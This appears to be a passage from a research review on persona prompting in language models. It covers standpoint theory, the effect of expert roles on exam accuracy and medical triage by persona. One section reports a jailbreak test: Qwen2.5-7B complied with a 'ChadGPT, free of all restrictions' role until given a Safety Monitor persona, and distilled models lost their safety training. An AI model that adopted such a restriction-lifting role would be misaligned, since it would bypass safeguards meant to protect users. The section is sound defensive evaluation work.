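Critics have accused standpoint theorists of essentialism, the belief that all members of a group, such as women, share a fixed nature. Susan Hekman made this charge against Hartsock in 1997. Hartsock replied that her argument concerned work and social conditions, which change over time. Wylie finds some basis for the charge in one part of Hartsock's early work, which used a psychoanalytic theory about infants and their carers to explain how women come to think differently from men. Harding had already criticised this explanation in 1986 because the traits supposedly typical of women closely resembled those that other writers attributed to African men and women alike. The rest of the theory does not depend on that psychoanalytic account. Patricia Hill Collins, for example, holds that Black women share some themes but express them differently depending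 on their class, region, age and sexual orientation.

Hekman also complained that nobody had explained why research that starts from oppressed people's lives should be more objective. Wylie answers that objectivity is a collection of virtues, such as fit with the evidence and power to explain it, and that researchers must check case by case whether a social position strengthens these virtues. It did in archaeology, where women challenged sexist assumptions in almost every branch as more of them entered the field. Nearly half the people at the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, disavowed any connection with feminism, so their social position seems to have helped many of them without a feminist standpoint.

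Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, argues against the belief that members of dominant groups cannot know much about oppression they do not experience. The belief follows from two premises Tilton finds in the literature, that only members of a marginalised group can achieve its standpoint and that people without the standpoint face severe limits on what they can know. Tilton thinks the conclusion is false and gives people an excuse for staying ignorant. For instance, the philosopher Kate Manne concentrated on straight, white women in *Down Girl* (2018), her book about misogyny, because she believed she would inevitably make a mess of anything broader.

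Tilton's counterexample involves two white feminists of the 1970s. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller published a groundbreaking book on rape that repeated the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. Gerda Lerner had criticised that myth three years earlier and explained how it also harmed Black women. Brownmiller's race made the mistake more likely, but Lerner's work shows that it was avoidable. Tilton therefore rejects the first premise. Oppressed people still have an advantage, because they have more direct evidence, have more reason to use it, and can compare the stereotypes with their own lives. Outsiders have to work harder to achieve a standpoint and may achieve it only in part, since standpoints come in degrees.

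Reading is part of that work, but Tilton argues that readers also need to talk to people who can tell them when they have misunderstood. Without those conversations, they risk what Mariana Ortega calls "loving, knowing ignorance", in which white feminists admire and cite women of colour but still misunderstand them.

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic theory but objects to the habit of deferring to whichever member of a group happens to be in the room. A journalist named Helen once offered him her notes for a story she had dropped, because she did not know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor whose parents came to the United States as skilled workers. He had no more experience than Helen of growing up in the sort of poor neighbourhood she had in mind, and if he had grown up in one, they would probably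 never have spoken. The advantages that get people into influential rooms also make them less typical of those they are supposed to represent.

Táíwò prefers the approach that residents took in Flint, Michigan, after the city switched its water supply in April 2014. Within a month they reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water. State officials insisted that the water was safe and later produced a report on lead levels that left out two contaminated samples. The residents recruited scientists with laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and proved the report fraudulent. The scientists could measure the problem the residents had noticed, and neither group had to accept the other's claims without question.

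### What a model could have or pass on

A prompt such as "You are a Black woman" names a social position. On Toole's and Tilton's accounts, occupying a social position is not enough to give even a real person a standpoint, so naming one in a prompt would not be enough to give a standpoint to a model. A user who wants the standpoint would do better to describe the viewpoint, for example that of a Black feminist sociologist, and preferably include some of the writing that sets it out.

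The simplest argument that a model cannot have a standpoint is that it has no social position to start from. It does not have to predict an employer's moods or find a way around a high kerb. Two personas of the same model also share their training text, so unless the user gives them different documents, they lack the difference in evidence that Wu's result depends on.

*Pressing Matters* (Ramsoomair, 2025) adds that a model without lived experience cannot notice what its training text leaves out. The argument relies on Miranda Fricker's idea of a hermeneutical gap, an experience that people cannot properly describe because their society has no concept for it. Before the term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s, a woman could still feel that something was wrong. A model trained only on earlier text would have no such feeling, and its training text would often describe the same behaviour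 as harmless flirting. The model might still piece the concept together from scattered complaints in letters and diaries, and researchers could test whether it does by training one on old text.

The argument on the other side starts from Toole and Tilton. If a man can learn about sexism from women's testimony, some of what he learns must be in the words, and a model trained on the same words may learn it too. For example, a model can explain colorism and may be able to apply the concept to a set of film posters that nobody has written about. This argument gives more support to the claim that a model can convey a standpoint than to the claim that it has one. Patricia Hill Collins writes that other people may record Black feminist thought but that Black women produce it, and a model that passes on their ideas is closer to a recording. The recording is also incomplete, because much of that thought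 was oral and came from mothers, teachers, musicians and preachers. Like the rooms Táíwò describes, the internet leaves people out. When he wrote in 2020, 44% of the world's population had no access to it.

These arguments lead to different expectations about disagreement within a group. If a model has little information about a group beyond its label, simulated members should give similar answers, or differ in ways unrelated to their circumstances. Ramsoomair expects this flattening because models favour the most common patterns in their data and developers steer them towards answers that few people will object to. If text conveys part of a standpoint, a model should reproduce the disagreements members have published, such as the Combahee River Collective's with other feminists, and miss those they have only talked about. Flattening should then be worst for groups that have published little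 about their disagreements.

Ramsoomair considers the reply that better data could fix the flat voice, and describes a case that supports it. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 sentences and 150 stories so that an AI version of him could talk to his family after his death. The developers needed Bommer's own words because a prompt that merely described a man with cancer would have given the model no details particular to his life.

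A second difference is whether a persona sounds like a group's members or like outsiders describing them, a comparison that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson have made with human participants. Outsiders' accounts can be honest but wrong. Tilton notes that oppressed people sometimes act out a stereotype because it is safer, so an observer may accurately record a performance. Both arguments are therefore consistent with a model repeating outsiders' mistakes if it was trained largely on their writing. To tell the arguments apart, researchers could give the model essays by members and then ask about subjects the essays do not mention. If the model has learned a way of interpreting events, its answers on these new subjects should also move closer to members' answers, whereas if it can only repeat testimony, it should improve only on the subjects in the essays. The imitation game would be a weaker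 test, because a model could convince judges from the group by repeating what members have often said.

The arguments also differ on which errors a model can catch. If text carries part of a standpoint, a model should be able to catch mistakes that someone has already corrected in writing. It could point out the racist myth in Brownmiller's book, for example, because Lerner and later Angela Davis criticised it in print. If a model can only repeat what is common in its data, it should miss a mistake whenever the mistake is more common than the correction. Neither argument explains how a model could discover something that nobody has yet reported. A model playing a Flint resident in May 2014 might have complained about the water, but only by guessing, and it might just as well have repeated the official assurance that the water was safe.

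When people misunderstand each other, they often stop to work out what the other person meant, and may find that they lack a shared concept. Ramsoomair, following José Medina, calls the useful discomfort of such moments "epistemic friction", and argues that when a model misunderstands someone, it hides this friction by producing more fluent text. Developers can reduce the problem by training models to ask questions and by storing users' corrections beyond a single conversation. Ramsoomair puts more trust in teaching users to question what models write. With either approach, a correction about the water in Flint would have had to start with someone who lived there.

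## Expert personas tested on questions with known answers

The simplest claim people make for expert roles is that they help a model answer more questions correctly. Researchers test this by asking the same questions with and without the role and counting the correct answers. This method doesn't require anyone to judge whether a response sounds like an expert's, but it cannot measure a persona's standpoint.

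### The early disagreement

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, had GPT-3.5 write a description of the ideal expert for each request and then answer as that expert. For "Describe the structure of an atom", the expert was a physicist with a deep understanding of subatomic particles. GPT-4 compared 500 pairs of answers and preferred the expert answer in 48.5% and the ordinary answer in 23%. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and LLM judges often give longer answers higher marks. This comparison did not test whether more of the answers were correct. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports that accuracy on reasoning questions improved by an average of 1%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

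Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* and found large gains. They told GPT-3.5 that it was an excellent maths teacher, sampled several replies, kept the best one in the conversation and then asked the question. Roles suited to each task improved accuracy on ten of twelve sets of questions. One task was to join the last letters of several names. Without a role, GPT-3.5 turned "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian" into "saznln". As a teacher, it went through the names one at a time and got the correct answer, "sann". Its accuracy on the whole set rose from 23.8% to 84.2%. The role seems to have worked largely by getting the model to show its steps, which it didn't do by default on this task. Adding "Let's think step by step" without a role raised accuracy to 53.2%.

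They also tried roles with no connection to the subject. These are the results on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five possible answers:

| Role given to GPT-3.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maths teacher | 63.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% |
| Police officer | 59.8% |
| Farmer | 59.8% |
| Doctor | 56.3% |
| Writer | 55.5% |
| No role | 53.5% |
| Careless student | 51.6% |
| Maths rookie | 45.3% |

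On AQuA's 254 test questions, the mathematician persona got only one more right than the police officer persona. The farmer persona produced more than half of the teacher persona's improvement over no role. Kong and colleagues report a further check that rules out prompt length as the cause. The friendly opening exchange and the suggestion that a competent adult is answering remain possible explanations.

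Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) found no such gain in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They collected 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as mother or boss. Their 2,410 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers school, university and professional subjects. The revised 2024 version covers nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. No role did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Roles from the question's field scored about 0.4 percentage points higher than roles from other fields.

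Zheng and colleagues then calculated how accurate the models would be if someone picked the best of the 162 roles for each question. Accuracy would rise a good deal, but their methods for predicting the best role fell far short of that, and most did little better than picking one at random. They conclude that for each question, some personas lead to the right answer. Luck could produce the same result, because a model that is unsure between four options will probably hit the correct one at least once in 162 attempts with slightly different wording. Repeating the calculation with 162 meaningless changes to the prompt would show how much of the improvement comes from the roles.

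### Three measures of a persona's effect

Luz de Araujo and colleagues turn each of their three requirements for personas into a number. Let M(p, T) be the share of correct answers on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) the share with no persona. Then:

Expertise Advantage = M(p, T) − M(∅, T), for an expert persona p

Robustness = the lowest value of M(p, T) − M(∅, T) among a set of irrelevant personas

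Fidelity = (pairs of personas in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

In an invented example, a model answers 70% of biology questions correctly without a persona and 72% as an expert in biology, so its Expertise Advantage is 2 points. If it scores 70% when its name is Fatima, 69% as Victor and 64% as Kai, its Robustness is −6 points (the ideal is zero), because only the name with the lowest score counts.

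Fidelity is Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose four personas with rising levels of education score 60%, 66%, 64% and 70%. Of the six possible pairs, five are in the expected order and one is reversed, so Fidelity is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Fidelity ignores how far apart the scores are, so four personas scoring 70.1%, 70.2%, 70.3% and 70.4% would produce a perfect 1. To avoid overinterpreting such small differences, Luz de Araujo and colleagues resampled the answers 10,000 times and reported a correlation only if its 95% range excluded zero.

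The experiments used nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models ranged from about 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on factual knowledge, logic and mathematics. Some expert personas were the same for a whole task, such as "an expert in biology". For others, Gemma-2-27B generated a suitable expert for each question at three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilisation. The irrelevant personas had one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours.

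### Experts, names and favourite colours

Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best. With personas at the middle level of detail, it improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. With highly specialised personas, Gemma-2-27B lost accuracy on 22% of tasks and gained on half as many. In history, expert personas helped or did no harm for every model, while in physics and engineering they hurt or did nothing.

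Names and colours did more harm than a badly chosen expert. The share of tasks on which at least one of these irrelevant personas significantly lowered accuracy ranged from 14% for Qwen2.5-3B with colours to 59% for Llama-3.1-70B with colours and Llama-3.1-8B with names. The largest drops were almost 30 points. Chance cannot explain the 59% or drops that large, but the 14% could be noise, because Robustness takes the worst of several results. If six colours had no effect and each had a 2.5% chance of producing a false drop, at least one would seem to do harm on about 14% of tasks.

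Telling a model "Your favorite color is red" doesn't remove any of its knowledge of mathematics. If that sentence can still change the model's score, then a change of a few points after "You are an expert in math" may have little to do with expertise. On 3% to 14% of tasks, depending on the model, even the worst irrelevant persona beat having no persona, so the baseline prompt is only one of many possible wordings and sometimes happens to score poorly.

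Across all models and tasks, relevant persona attributes had small effects in the expected direction. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points with each extra level of education, 0.8 with each step towards a more specialised expert and 0.2 with each step towards the right field. Going from an unrelated expert to one in exactly the right field therefore raised accuracy by about 0.4 points, the same as Zheng and colleagues' estimate for matching the role to the subject.

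The advantage of specialists may come from the topic named in their label rather than from their role. For example, "expert in properties of the ceiling function" identifies the part of mathematics the question is about. Gemma-2-27B wrote these labels after reading the questions, and it was larger than six of the nine models that received them, so the smaller models may have benefited from a larger model's hint. A prompt such as "This question is about the ceiling function" would give the same hint without a role.

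Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to make the models less sensitive to irrelevant details. In one version, the prompt explained that only relevant attributes should affect the quality of the answer. In another, the model answered without a persona and then revised its answer with one. A third combined the two. These methods brought Robustness closer to zero for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B without losing the benefit of expert roles, but they made the smaller models worse. With the ordinary prompt, larger models were no more robust than small ones.

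### Lower exam scores with an expert role

Hu and colleagues report more harm from personas. They tested six models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and wrote twelve personas in three lengths. The mathematician persona, for example, ranged from "You are a mathematician" to a paragraph of about 150 tokens (word fragments). On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B, whose baseline elsewhere in the paper is 71.7%.

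The scoring method may explain part of the difference from Kong and colleagues' results. For each exam question, Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D immediately after the question, and took the highest as its answer. Because the models did not write out their answers, a role that helps by encouraging step-by-step work could not help here.

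The losses varied enormously between models:

| Model | No persona | Average of twelve personas | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

The "matched persona" was not always an expert. None of the twelve personas was a social scientist, so Hu and colleagues used a "helpful assistant" for social sciences and for the group of subjects that MMLU calls "other". With that persona, Llama's score in social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, but it scored 68.0% on the "other" subjects. Guessing would give 25%, so lost access to knowledge cannot alone explain the social sciences score. The gap between the two scores looks more like a fault in format or scoring, for example if the system message made the model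 choose one answer letter more often regardless of the question.

In the results by subject, Qwen2.5-7B's scores with a real matched expert persona did not change, staying at 68.3% in science and mathematics and 63.6% in the humanities. The whole loss came from the subjects where it played a helpful assistant. A separate comparison in the paper shows losses in all four groups, so the two sets of results do not agree. Together they show that a persona in the system prompt can lower an exam score, but they are weaker evidence that expertise causes the loss.

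### Format, tone and refusals

To test longer answers, Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, and had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, score the answers from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised scores for extracting information (by 0.65), science (0.60) and reasoning (0.40), and also for writing and role-play. They lowered scores for coding (by 0.65), humanities (0.20) and mathematics (0.10). Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help where format and tone matter and hurt where the model must recall facts or follow strict logic.

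But each category contains only ten questions, with two marked answers to each, so the loss of 0.10 in mathematics could come from a single answer whose mark fell from 9 to 7. In coding, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 7.40 to 6.75, but the reported margins of error were 0.58 and 1.0, so this may also be noise. The results for Mistral-7B are clearer and do not fit the theory. Its average over all 80 conversations fell from 8.74 to 7.16, and it got worse in all eight categories, including writing and role-play. Asked for the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, for example, Mistral correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. With a mathematician persona, it added 3 and 6 and found nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one.

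Hu and colleagues' sorting of the categories is also less firm than it looks. They place reasoning, where scores rose, among the tasks that depend on format, and mathematics, where scores fell, among those that depend on recall and strict logic. It would be hard to predict those placements without knowing the scores. Elsewhere in the paper, they list reasoning without examples among the abilities that a model learns in pretraining and that a persona can damage.

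A persona called Safety Monitor made models refuse more harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, a collection of prompts designed to get around safety training, the refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. The five-token version produced about half of that gain. By default, Qwen2.5-7B went along with a prompt telling it to play "ChadGPT, free of all restrictions", but it refused when given the Safety Monitor persona.

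The set has 79 prompts, so the increase amounts to 14 more refusals. Refusals also rose on two larger sets, though by less for Qwen2.5-7B. The long persona includes an instruction to keep "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", which might work just as well without a job title. All the requests in these tests were meant to be harmful, so the results do not show whether the persona also made the models refuse harmless ones.

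### Reasoning models and random roles

Two of the six models learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that works through a problem at length before answering. Almost any persona raised these two models' scores in reasoning, coding and science. In coding, R1-Qwen-7B scored 5.10 without a persona, an average of 6.33 across all twelve personas, and 6.55 with the software engineer persona. Hu and colleagues think that any long, structured text in the prompt triggers the reasoning these models learned from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-3.5 solved more algebra problems with a police officer persona, perhaps for a similar reason.

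These two models refused almost no harmful requests, whichever persona they had. Hu and colleagues believe that training them to copy DeepSeek-R1, with no examples of refusal, erased the original models' safety training. A safety monitor persona would then have had no safety training to strengthen, which fits the view that a persona shifts the model among speakers it has already learned.

### Do instructions crowd out recall?

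Two of Hu and colleagues' results support their idea that a persona makes the model follow instructions at the expense of recalling facts. Longer personas did more harm, and Llama lost far more on the exam than Mistral. Hu and colleagues consider Llama the most tuned to follow system prompts and Mistral the least. But longer personas also contain more text, and Llama's score fell by 4.4 points when Hu and colleagues merely removed its default system prompt, so any unfamiliar text in that position might do harm. To test this, researchers would have to compare the mathematician persona with 150 tokens of neutral text, such as a description of a town, and with an instruction unrelated to roles.

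In the test with the newest models, assigning a role made them much worse at obeying the user's other instructions, the opposite of what we would expect if personas strengthened instruction-following. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had assigned a role and made a second version of each without it. They then added constraints that a program can check, such as no commas, exactly eight sentences or a fixed closing phrase, to both versions. With the role, the share of responses that met the constraints fell by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4, 29 for Gemini 3 Flash and 30 for Llama-3.3-70B. Four Qwen3.5 models lost between 25 and 29 points. Roles tend to produce longer replies, but adjusting for length hardly changed the estimate, so length was not the cause.

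A narrower version of the explanation could still be true. Perhaps the model follows the persona at the expense of everything else, including the user's other instructions and the facts. If so, any demanding instruction should lower exam scores, whether or not it mentions a role. Ji and colleagues' own measure of factual correctness cannot show whether this is true, because whether roles seemed to help or hurt depended on which LLM judge marked the answers.

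### PRISM, a persona the model can switch off

Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM that uses a persona only for requests where it is likely to help. The model produces all of its own training material, in five steps:

1. The model writes requests that suit each of the twelve personas.
2. It answers each request once with the persona and once without.
3. It compares the two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. The persona's answer wins only if the model picks it both times.
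4. The researchers train a small classifier, the gate, to predict from the model's internal representation of a request whether the persona's answer would win.
5. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to give the winning answers without the persona's description in the prompt.

The gate computes a number between 0 and 1 for each user request. If the number is at least 0.5, the adapter switches on; otherwise, the original model answers.

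Step 3 uses a double comparison because a simpler method, in which the model marked each answer separately, failed. Under that method, Mistral preferred its own answers as a mathematician 68% of the time, although an outside judge's average mark for its mathematics fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with that persona. Mistral was giving high marks to long explanations, including wrong ones. When a model marks its own expert-persona answers, the marks can therefore rise even though the answers have become worse.

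With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B kept its exam score of 71.7%, while its MT-Bench average rose from 7.56 to 7.76 and its refusals of harmful requests rose from 60.3% to 63.7%. The exam score held steady because the gate switched the adapter on for only about 6% of the exam questions. For the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the gate almost never used the adapter, sending 97.6% and 99.4% of requests to the original model. Mistral's MT-Bench average rose from 8.74 to 8.99, but training on the persona answers without a gate had already raised it to 8.90. PRISM is a sensible way to give a model a role's manner without lowering its exam accuracy, but it does not raise that accuracy.

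### Changing the model's personality from inside

Persona prompts add text, so the effect of the persona is hard to separate from that of a longer prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* by changing the model's internal activity directly. They studied personality traits, not occupations, so their results bear only indirectly on expert roles. For each of the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and openness, they looked for neurons whose activity differed between examples of people high and low in the trait. Then, while the model answered ordinary test questions, they increased the activity of neurons linked to the chosen end of the trait and suppressed those linked to the other end.

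In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings (high and low for each trait) improved instruction-following, by an average of 10.9 to 15.1 points. All ten also lowered scores on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, with low extraversion causing an average loss of 39.5 points. This is the trade-off that Hu and colleagues describe, and the opposite of Ji and colleagues' result for instructions. But extraversion cannot explain why both its high and low settings improved instruction-following. Disturbing these neurons may improve it whatever the trait, and changing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would test this.

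Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The effect on instruction-following was strong at every size. The effect on reasoning and arithmetic was largest at 7 billion and almost disappeared at 14 billion. They take this to mean that larger models develop reasoning that is harder to disturb. The drop between 7 and 14 billion fits that interpretation, but the earlier rise may have occurred because the smallest model had little accuracy to lose. It started at only 11.7% on BBH, whereas the 7-billion model started at 66.7%. Prompts may also affect models differently than changes to neurons do, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that robustness did not improve with size in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

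Chen and colleagues also propose choosing traits for each new question by looking up which ones solved the most similar old question. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this raised accuracy from 42% with the best single trait to 52%. The comparison covered 44 questions and favored the new method. If four traits had solved the old question, the method got four attempts at the new one and was counted as correct if any of them succeeded, whereas a real user would have no way of knowing which of the four answers to believe.

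### Why the results disagree

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gains, of up to 44 percentage points, from tests on 20 models. The prompt told the model that it was an expert in some field and should use that expertise to think step by step. The largest gain was on AQuA, where Gemma 3 12B scored 23.2% when asked only to think step by step and 67.3% when also given a role.

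The baseline is suspiciously low. Guessing among five options gives 20%, and the same model solved over 85% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K without a role. The way the researchers extracted the answers is a more likely cause than poor reasoning. Unless a response contained a phrase such as "The answer is", their program took the first letter from A to E that could be an answer, which could easily be the wrong one. A role that led the model to state its answer more plainly would then raise the score without making more answers correct.

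Other results from the same experiment also make it hard to attribute the 44-point gain to added expertise. The answers in GSM8K are numbers, which are harder to confuse with ordinary text. On that test, the chosen role changed the scores of the OpenAI models and of the open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters by between −1.4 and +2.3 points, compared with the better of the two prompts without a role. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice set about everyday science, Phi-4 fell from 73.2% with no role to 40.0% with one, a loss of 33 points that is hard to explain by missing expertise.

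The choice of role can also inflate the results. Khan and colleagues ran all eight of their roles on GPT-4o-mini and kept the best one for each task. The highest of eight noisy scores is partly due to luck. They used the same selected roles for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On AQuA, GPT-4.1 scored 82.7% with the selected role, 80.3% with no role, and 68.5% with a role that a model had proposed for itself.

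Differences between models also matter. In 2023, assigning GPT-3.5 a role could make it write out steps that it would otherwise have skipped. Later post-training made models work step by step by default, so assigning a role now helps less. On this account, the early gains were real but came from offsetting a weakness that developers have since fixed.

Small changes in wording can have effects as large as many of the reported gains. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, "you are a math teacher" gave 57.1% accuracy on AQuA, and the full version with the opening exchange gave 63.8%. Zheng and colleagues found that models did slightly better when told they were talking to someone in a role than when assigned the role themselves. A test with one sentence per role cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of its wording, so researchers would need several wordings of each role and several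 neutral texts of the same length.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion drawn from the same responses. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that expert roles increased the depth of expertise in answers to open-ended questions but made the answers less clear. An average of the two measures would rise or fall depending on how much weight clarity received.

None of these studies measured exam accuracy on the strongest public models of December 2026. The newest models they tested on questions with clear answer keys are OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models from 2025, which already score so high that a role can add little. On OpenBookQA, GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.2% when Khan and colleagues only asked it to think step by step, and the same when they also gave it an expert role.

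## Professional roles tested on medical triage and open-ended advice

Exam scores count every wrong answer equally, but in medicine, telling a stroke patient to stay at home is a far worse mistake than sending someone with a sore throat to hospital. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, tested how giving models professional roles affects triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. They used five medical models: MedGemma-27B and four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 with 7 to 72 billion parameters. All five are much weaker than the best public models of December 2026.

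The models triaged 1,466 patients who had gone to an emergency department with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, and 201 patients with more routine complaints. They had to choose between staying at home, routine care and emergency care for each patient. The system prompts differed in only one sentence, which assigned the model the role of emergency physician, emergency nurse, bold emergency physician, cautious emergency physician or helpful assistant. The no-persona baseline left this sentence out.

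### Better on emergencies, worse on routine cases

The emergency roles raised accuracy on the emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points but often lowered it on the routine cases. The paper's abstract describes the loss as comparable to the gain, but the results section puts it at about 10 points. The results section also reports a drop of about 20 points for some smaller models in routine care, but that drop is in consistency (how often the letter a model writes matches the letter to which it gives the highest probability), so 10 points is the better figure for accuracy.

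Abdullahi and colleagues also write that the gains and losses offset each other across all cases, leaving a modest improvement. Emergency cases outnumber routine ones by seven to one, so a 20-point gain on emergency cases and a 10-point loss on routine ones would leave an overall gain of about 16 points. Either the typical gain was well below 20 points, or the overall figure gives the two groups equal weight.

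The researchers also measured calibration. The usual method sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

Expected calibration error = Σ over groups [ share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence| ]

On emergency cases, the medical roles cut calibration error by about 20 points, which may simply reflect the gain in accuracy. Suppose a model is 85% confident about every case and correct on 60% of them, an error of 25 points. If a role raises its accuracy to 80% and its confidence stays the same, the error falls to 5 points, even though the model is no better at recognising which of its answers are wrong. On routine cases, where accuracy fell, calibration got worse.

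### A lower threshold for emergencies

A role could raise accuracy on emergencies by helping the model tell them apart from other cases, or just by lowering the threshold, so that the model needs less evidence to call something an emergency. In the invented example below, a model without a role detects 67% of true emergencies and raises a false alarm for 20% of other patients. With a lower threshold, it detects 89% but raises false alarms for 50%. The last row shows a role that adds knowledge instead.

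| Invented model | Emergencies detected | False alarms | Correct calls if 90 of 100 patients are emergencies | Correct calls if 10 of 100 are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 67% | 20% | 68 | 79 |
| Role lowers the threshold | 89% | 50% | 85 | 54 |
| Role adds knowledge | 89% | 20% | 88 | 81 |

If 90 of 100 patients have emergencies, the model without a role correctly classifies 60 of the emergencies and 8 of the non-emergencies, 68 in total. Lowering the threshold for calling a case an emergency raises the total to 85, because the model catches 20 more emergencies and wrongly flags only 3 more patients. If only 10 of the 100 patients have emergencies, the same change catches 2 more emergencies but wrongly flags 27 more patients, so the total falls from 79 to 54.

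Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, has a measure for how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, whatever their threshold:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0. In the example, d′ is 1.28 without a role and 1.23 with the lower threshold, so the model is no better at recognising emergencies. If the role adds knowledge, d′ rises to 2.07.

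Abdullahi and colleagues' results look more like the lower threshold, because accuracy rose where emergencies were common and fell where they were rare. Better recognition of emergencies should not have made a model worse at routine cases. The paper's other figures are harder to interpret. A medical role raised risk propensity, the share of all cases that a model classifies as emergencies, by up to 0.21 (for HuatuoGPT-7B). But most of these patients had gone to hospital with a suspected stroke, so better recognition of true emergencies would also have raised that share.

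Over-triage means treating a low-risk case as urgent, and under-triage means treating a high-risk case as non-urgent. The researchers divided the number of over-triage errors by the number of under-triage errors. Medical roles raised this ratio by up to 0.76, with the largest increase in HuatuoGPT-70B. The ratio can rise because the model has a lower threshold for calling a case urgent or because it has better knowledge. In the invented group with 90 emergencies, it rises from 0.07 to 0.51 when the threshold falls and to 0.20 when knowledge improves. Still, a rise of 0.76 is hard to explain by knowledge alone. A model that started at 0.07 would have to eliminate more than 90% of its missed emergencies to raise the ratio that much without adding false alarms.

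The evidence therefore favours a lower threshold, but it does not rule out some added knowledge. Researchers would need each persona's detection and false-alarm rates to settle this, but the paper combines the two kinds of error into a ratio.

A lower threshold may be a sensible response to the prompt. People who see an emergency physician are more likely to have an emergency than people who see a family doctor, so the role contains a hint about the patients. Abdullahi and colleagues did not test a family doctor, which they acknowledge as a limitation. If that role improved performance on routine cases and worsened it on emergencies, the hint would probably be the cause. Researchers could also replace the role with a plain sentence, such as "Most of these patients are seriously ill", and see whether it has the same effect.

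Accuracy also counts a missed stroke and an unnecessary trip to hospital as equally bad, which few doctors would accept. Some systems might benefit from a lower threshold for sending patients to hospital. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a test in which ChatGPT Health told patients to seek care within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed immediate emergency care. If a system already sends every emergency to hospital, lowering the threshold would only add false alarms.

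The words "bold" and "cautious" were a poor way to set the threshold for calling a case an emergency. HuatuoGPT-72B called 72% of cases emergencies as a cautious physician and 69% as a bold one. For MedGemma, the figures were 85% and 87%. The instruction is ambiguous, since a cautious doctor might send more people to hospital for fear of missing a stroke, or fewer for fear of alarming them. A rule such as "If in doubt, choose emergency care" would be clearer.

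### What the clinicians could judge

The models also answered 466 patient questions designed to elicit unsafe behaviour, such as diagnosing with too much confidence or spreading health misinformation. Three LLM judges, GPT-5 and the two largest HuatuoGPT models, ranked the answers. Their agreement was barely above chance, but on average they ranked answers given with medical personas as safer, more helpful and more accurate. Two of these judges were ranking their own answers. The exceptions included questions about practising medicine without a licence, where HuatuoGPT-70B's answers ranked higher for safety and helpfulness with no persona than with the emergency physician persona.

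Goldman counts appraisals by other experts among the evidence a novice can use, and three clinicians provided such appraisals here. Two were physicians with more than ten years' experience, and the third had recently graduated. All three co-authored the paper, but they did not know which persona had produced which answer. For each task, they compared 50 pairs of answers, each pairing a medical persona's answer with a non-medical persona's, and said how confident they were in each choice.

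On the safety questions, they preferred the medical persona in 77.5% of the choices they made with at least 50% confidence. Their agreement was moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure comes from only 16 answers.

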